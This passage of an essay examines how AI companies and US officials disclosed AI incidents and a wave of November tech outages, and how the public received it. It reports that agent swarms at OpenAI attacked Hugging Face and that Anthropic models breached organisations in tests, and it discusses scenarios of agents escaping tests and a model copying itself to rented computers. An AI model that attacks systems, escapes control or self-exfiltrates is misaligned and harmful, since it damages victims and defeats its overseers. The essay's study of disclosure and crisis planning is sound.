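Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed the July attack three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out the attack. OpenAI can't have concealed its role before then, because it did not yet know. On 18 August it announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, and on 26 August, 37 days after the discovery, OpenAI and two research groups published detailed reports. Investigators had to reconstruct what nearly 700 agents had done, which would explain some of that time.

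The delay at Anthropic was longer. Anadolu Agency reported the company's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April. Part of that time may also have passed before anybody at Anthropic noticed. If so, the company was not hiding the breaches during that period, but a developer that takes months to notice a break-in cannot warn anyone in the meantime. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* says that AI firms often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

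The dates don't show that any company kept quiet because it feared a public panic, so they don't establish that these delays were elite panic. A company may also fear lawsuits, regulators and embarrassment, or want to finish its investigation. As with Japan's radiation forecasts, one clue to its motive is whether it also kept the news from the victim or the police.

Telling the victim is often more urgent than telling the public. Suppose an AI agent copies passwords from a hospital's supplier on 1 May, and the AI company informs the supplier on 1 July. Anyone else who has obtained the passwords has had 61 days to use them. A phone call on 2 May would have cut that to a day, but a press release that day might have shown thieves where to look.

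### What officials said in November

During the outages most American officials said they saw no sign of an attack, but they differed in how much doubt they admitted.

| Date | Official | Reassurance | What he left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Markwayne Mullin, homeland security secretary | No sign of an attack "as of yet" | The cause |
| 13 November | President Trump, through a Fox News reporter | It did not seem to be an attack | Whether old equipment was to blame |
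| 16 November | JD Vance, vice president | No crisis was coming | The need to "be prepared for everything" |
| 17 November | Trump | "It's fine" | Nothing |
| 17 November | Marco Rubio, secretary of state | "Zero evidence" of hostile actors | Whether AI had played a part |
| 18 November | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Separate outages due to maintenance | Anything beyond "what we know today" |
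| 18 November | Christopher Raia, deputy director of the FBI | No evidence of an attack | What later evidence might show |
| 22 November | Clayton | People should stay "resilient" | How many more disruptions would come |

On the evening of the flight halt, Mullin told reporters that he had no reason to believe the country was under threat, but he didn't rule out a cyberattack, according to Rediff's *No threat behind grounding of flights* (2026). That was about as much as he could honestly say. But he then called the Microsoft outage a separate issue, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not yet know what had gone wrong with its own network.

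Trump gave a weaker reason for ruling out an attack, which was that nobody had claimed credit for one, according to RedState's *Trump Gives Critical Update on What Went Wrong* (2026). Spies and thieves seldom claim credit, and an AI agent acting outside its limits would not either. In July, OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Trump also blamed old equipment, and the FAA's later account of an overloaded network broadly supports him and his transportation secretary, Sean Duffy. But Duffy had an interest in that explanation, since he asked for $50 billion in emergency funding that night.

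Duffy first announced that the fault affected all of the FAA's regional control centres. The FAA later put the number at 17 of 22 and was still looking for the precise root cause, according to IBTimes UK's *Marco Rubio Says US Is 'Not Under Systemic Attack'* (2026). The error did little harm, since the flights had to stop either way. Officials risk such mistakes when they try to be first, but they can correct them without much embarrassment if they have called the first figure provisional.

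Officials did worse when people asked about AI. HeadTopics' *Republicans and MAGA demand answers as Trump downplays tech outages* reports that on Monday, 16 November, Mullin passed on a tech-savvy acquaintance's theory that faster AI-driven programs might be overwhelming old systems, and said it made sense to him. The next day, FAA head Bryan Bedford said that AI had definitely played no part in the flight halt. The Daily Beast's *Trump Sends in Top Goon to Clean Up His Tech Meltdown Mess* reports that Rubio, speaking in Manila, declined to speculate about AI. These statements can all be true, because Bedford was talking about one failure and Mullin about several. But anyone who heard all three in two days would have had trouble working out what the government believed.

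Clayton's testimony to a House committee on 18 November was better. He said that the American people should be asking these questions, and that the outages were separate failures "based on what we know today". The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026) reports that he also described a substantial increase in threats from Iran, without connecting it to the outages. If the experiments on uncertainty and expert disagreement carry over to a crisis, Clayton's caveat probably reduced trust in the government less than the mixed answers about AI did.

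Officials and their critics also used "unrelated" in different senses. At the hearing, Clayton called the incidents unrelated, and Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, replied that they were not coincidences because everyone was "frantically patching systems". Both could be right, since separate incidents could all result from rushed patching. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, notes that the witnesses repeatedly mentioned patching without saying that AI had found the flaws. Bank executives and National Security Agency officials had reportedly told lawmakers in private that it had.

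This is the closest thing to withheld information in the November record. Nobody has shown that fear of panic was the reason. Clayton may have thought the link to AI was unproven, and a bank has good reason not to advertise that it is repairing many flaws at once. The effect may also have been smaller than it seems, because senators and journalists were publicly explaining the link by the same day.

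### Whether people believed them

Reporters and politicians thought the reassurance was failing. Trump's remark that "things like that happen" did little to calm the country, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump faces criticism as allies press the White House for answers*. Meghan McCain, a conservative commentator, wrote that nobody who had lived through Covid believed it was all a coincidence. Laura Loomer, a prominent Trump supporter, accused the country's leaders, without evidence, of lying about a coordinated attack. Brian Harrell, a homeland security official in Trump's first term, said in Mint's *Cascade of outages triggers conspiracy theories—and finger-pointing* that the media strategy was "creating less confidence".

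These people follow politics for a living, and some of them gain attention by being outraged. Mint also reports that thousands of TikTok videos with the hashtag "cyberattack" drew more than 14 million views in a week. But one person can account for several views, and some viewers may have watched the videos to laugh at them. Nobody measured trust just before and just after Clayton spoke, so we don't know how many people he persuaded.

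Karoline Leavitt, Trump's former press secretary, did change her tone. She said on television that the White House needed to be more transparent, then praised it later that day for putting Clayton on air. She is a loyal ally, so her shift is weak evidence of how sceptics reacted. It fits Mileti and Sorensen's advice to give reasons, though, because Trump had told reporters that the outages were fine, while Clayton explained that organisations were taking old systems offline to repair them and running into trouble.

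During the same days as the outages, researchers found malicious code in scripts associated with 178 organisations that used software from the company Optimizely (Matthews, 2026, *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages*). An official could correctly say that no cyberattack had caused the outages, but someone who had just read about a confirmed cyberattack could reasonably think the official was lying. Mentioning the real attack in the same statement would have removed the apparent contradiction.

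People also judge officials by what they do. Ray's (2026) *JD Vance Dismisses Fears of Impending Crisis After Tech Outages* reports that Vance told Fox News that when friends asked him whether to build a bunker or stock up on food and water, he said no. The advice on food and water was odd, because the government's emergency website recommends that households keep some. He later pulled out of a New York conference less than half an hour before he was due on stage, to attend urgent meetings about the outages. His office did not say who was taking part or what was on the agenda, according to Fakti.bg's *Vance Skips Key New York Meeting Due to Series of Technology Outages*. A vice president has good reason to attend such meetings, but changing plans suddenly without explanation invites people to guess.

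Mullin seems to have considered this problem and drawn the wrong lesson. Democrats criticised him for taking a private jet to a college football game that weekend. He told the House committee that changing his plans could have made people worry that he doubted it was safe to fly. Here an official did cite public alarm as his reason, but he was defending a trip he had already taken, not withholding facts. Anyone who suspected that the government was not taking the outages seriously would have found more support for that suspicion in his going to the game than in his cancelling the trip.

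Rubio responded differently when asked about the same worry, that anxiety could lead people to stockpile goods or withdraw their money. He stressed the government's responsibility to explain what it knew. He also called the failures unsettling and said that officials found them unsettling in their own lives too, which is close to what Sandman and Lanard advise.

### Companies that expect a backlash

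In October Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of an AI disaster. In their scenarios, AI agents that escape from a test or criminals who misuse a model launch a cyberattack that disrupts banks, the internet, electricity or water. Several insiders expected a major incident within six to 12 months, according to summaries of the report by Digital Trends and NDTV. OpenAI told Axios that it uses the scenarios to prepare and does not consider them inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

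Executives expect a disaster to anger the public and turn people against AI and its best-known leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. This is plausible, since most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little trust in such leaders. It is also different from expecting the public to panic, as the disaster myth does, because a voter who wants to ban a technology after it has cut off his water is weighing the consequences.

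Fear of anger may be worse for openness than fear of panic, because it can outlast the danger, as it seems to have done at TEPCO. The accounts of Axios's report contain no claim that the companies plan to hide anything. The companies reportedly want to brief Congress early so that they can influence new rules and keep lawmakers from writing them in anger. They could pursue these aims candidly, but wanting to shape a law gives them a reason to be selective about what they tell Congress.

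If the insiders are serious about their forecast, households could use it now. If a named engineer tells a family which services are most at risk and how long they might be down, the family can decide whether to store three days of water or ten. An anonymous prediction of disaster alarms people without giving them details that would help them act.

The retellings of Axios's account also show how quickly the facts about an AI incident can become unclear. Digital Trends says that "rogue AI agents" reportedly hit two South Korean banks, while NDTV describes a hacker in China who allegedly used AI tools to steal customers' data. Both cite the security firm CrowdStrike, which described an attacker using the tools, so a person was probably in charge. After a real disaster, the first reports may well be wrong about whether a person or a machine decided to attack. The public would want to know this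 early, because it affects whom they blame and what they should expect next.

### Plans for reporting incidents

President Trump told a technology conference in September that warnings about AI were "all a hoax". In November his AI task force discussed, among other things, how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair and the Defense Department's technology chief, discussed progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. The group also looked for ways to let companies disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal trouble. It announced no mandatory reporting, according to IBTimes UK.

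These plans cover reporting to the authorities. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about threats, but Congress had extended it only until early December. If it lapses, company lawyers will have one more reason to advise against sharing. Renewing it may bring more reports to the government, but the public will hear of them only if someone publishes them.

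The protection can increase what the authorities learn while reducing what the public learns. Suppose that without it, 10 companies in 100 report a break-in and all 10 cases become public, while with it, 60 report and the government publishes a summary of 5. Whether the public is safer depends on what the authorities do with the other 55 reports, and the public can't check. Most of the protection's benefit would remain if the government had to publish each case once the flaw was repaired, without the company's name if necessary.

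Trump's "hoax" remark makes any later warning harder to deliver. People who hear an alert about an AI attack may remember the word but forget that he was talking about machines taking over the world, not about hacked banks.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that governments should list many different scenarios and ask what they would have to be able to do in each. They advise against preparing for whichever disaster looks most likely, because nobody can predict AI well enough. Their four classes of scenario are concentration of power, loss of control over AI, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

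For each pairing of an action and a scenario, a rater judges whether the action applies, whether the government could do it in time, and whether it is necessary, then scores its effectiveness and side effects from one to three. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice, and they treat the results as tentative. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. Coordination between institutions ranked near the top under almost every strategy they tried.

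In one hypothetical example, an unreleased AI model copies itself to rented computers. A planner should ask who would detect this, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult and what legal powers it would need. The planner should also ask who would tell the public, and can ask the same five questions about a public warning.

If hackers have altered a city's water treatment, a warning is necessary, because residents can protect themselves only if they know. It is also urgent, because in a city of 480,000 people who each drink a glass of tap water every four hours, residents drink another 120,000 glasses for every hour the warning is delayed. If a model has copied itself to rented computers, residents can do nothing about it that day, so a warning would do little to protect them. Officials may still want to announce it within days to keep people's trust, but they have time to check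 the facts first. In both cases, the government can warn people in time only if it has prepared the message and the channel beforehand, as Hawaii's missing retraction showed.

### When silence is justified

The best reason to keep a flaw secret is that nobody has repaired it yet. Announcing it would show attackers where to look, while customers could often do little except wait. This reason no longer applies once the repair is ready. Google's security researchers reported in November that attackers had used an AI system to turn published repairs into working attacks without human help, according to Yeni Şafak's *Vance says US sees no crisis coming*. So once a company releases a repair, attackers may know about the flaw even if the company doesn't announce it.

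If attackers need one day to turn a software patch into an attack, and a customer takes 15 days to install the patch, the customer is exposed for 14 days. A plain announcement that the patch is urgent might persuade the customer to install it in three days, which cuts the exposure to two days. But hurried patches can themselves cause outages, so a bank that rushes should warn its customers that its services may be interrupted. Parks (2026), in *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*, reports that Clayton warned the whole country on 22 November that disruptions would continue because of AI and computing updates.

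Officials should keep the public informed during an investigation, even when they have good reason to withhold a conclusion. By 18 November, five days after the flight halt, investigators had not determined its root cause, and the FBI was helping to review the incident, according to The Rio Times' *Rubio Sees No Evidence of US Outage Hack* (2026). If officials had waited for the result before saying anything, millions of people would have heard rumours for five days with no official account to compare them with.

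After three teenagers were kidnapped in Israel, a military gag order left the public without official information. Simon (2026) recalls in *The Crowd in the Machine* that his earlier research on the case found people passing news through WhatsApp instead. Unverified claims spread faster than anybody could check them, and no authority corrected them. The gag order may have been right for the search, and one case can't show that there would have been fewer rumours without it, but it does show that official silence won't stop people from talking.

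The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure can cause a bank run. If a bank announces that a flaw could freeze its payments next week, customers may rush to withdraw their money today. A bank can defend a few hours of silence while it arranges extra cash or finishes a repair. But if the news leaks first, customers will wonder what else the bank has kept from them. Reassurance also has to match what customers can see. Chase said on 16 November that customers still had access to their accounts, but WFTV's *Rubio says there's 'zero' information that US outages are linked* reports that customers at several institutions were having trouble with online access. A statement about balances will not calm customers who can't log in unless the bank also tells them when the login will work again.

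Officials can reduce the risk by giving advice early. Two days after the bank problems, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, told readers to resist panic, protect their passwords, buy basic emergency supplies and keep more cash at home in case a bank was down for a day or two. If roughly 130 million American households each withdrew $200 at different times over a year, banks would have to supply about $70 million a day. If they all did so in one weekend, after an attack had begun, they would try to withdraw $26 billion, and many cash machines would run out.
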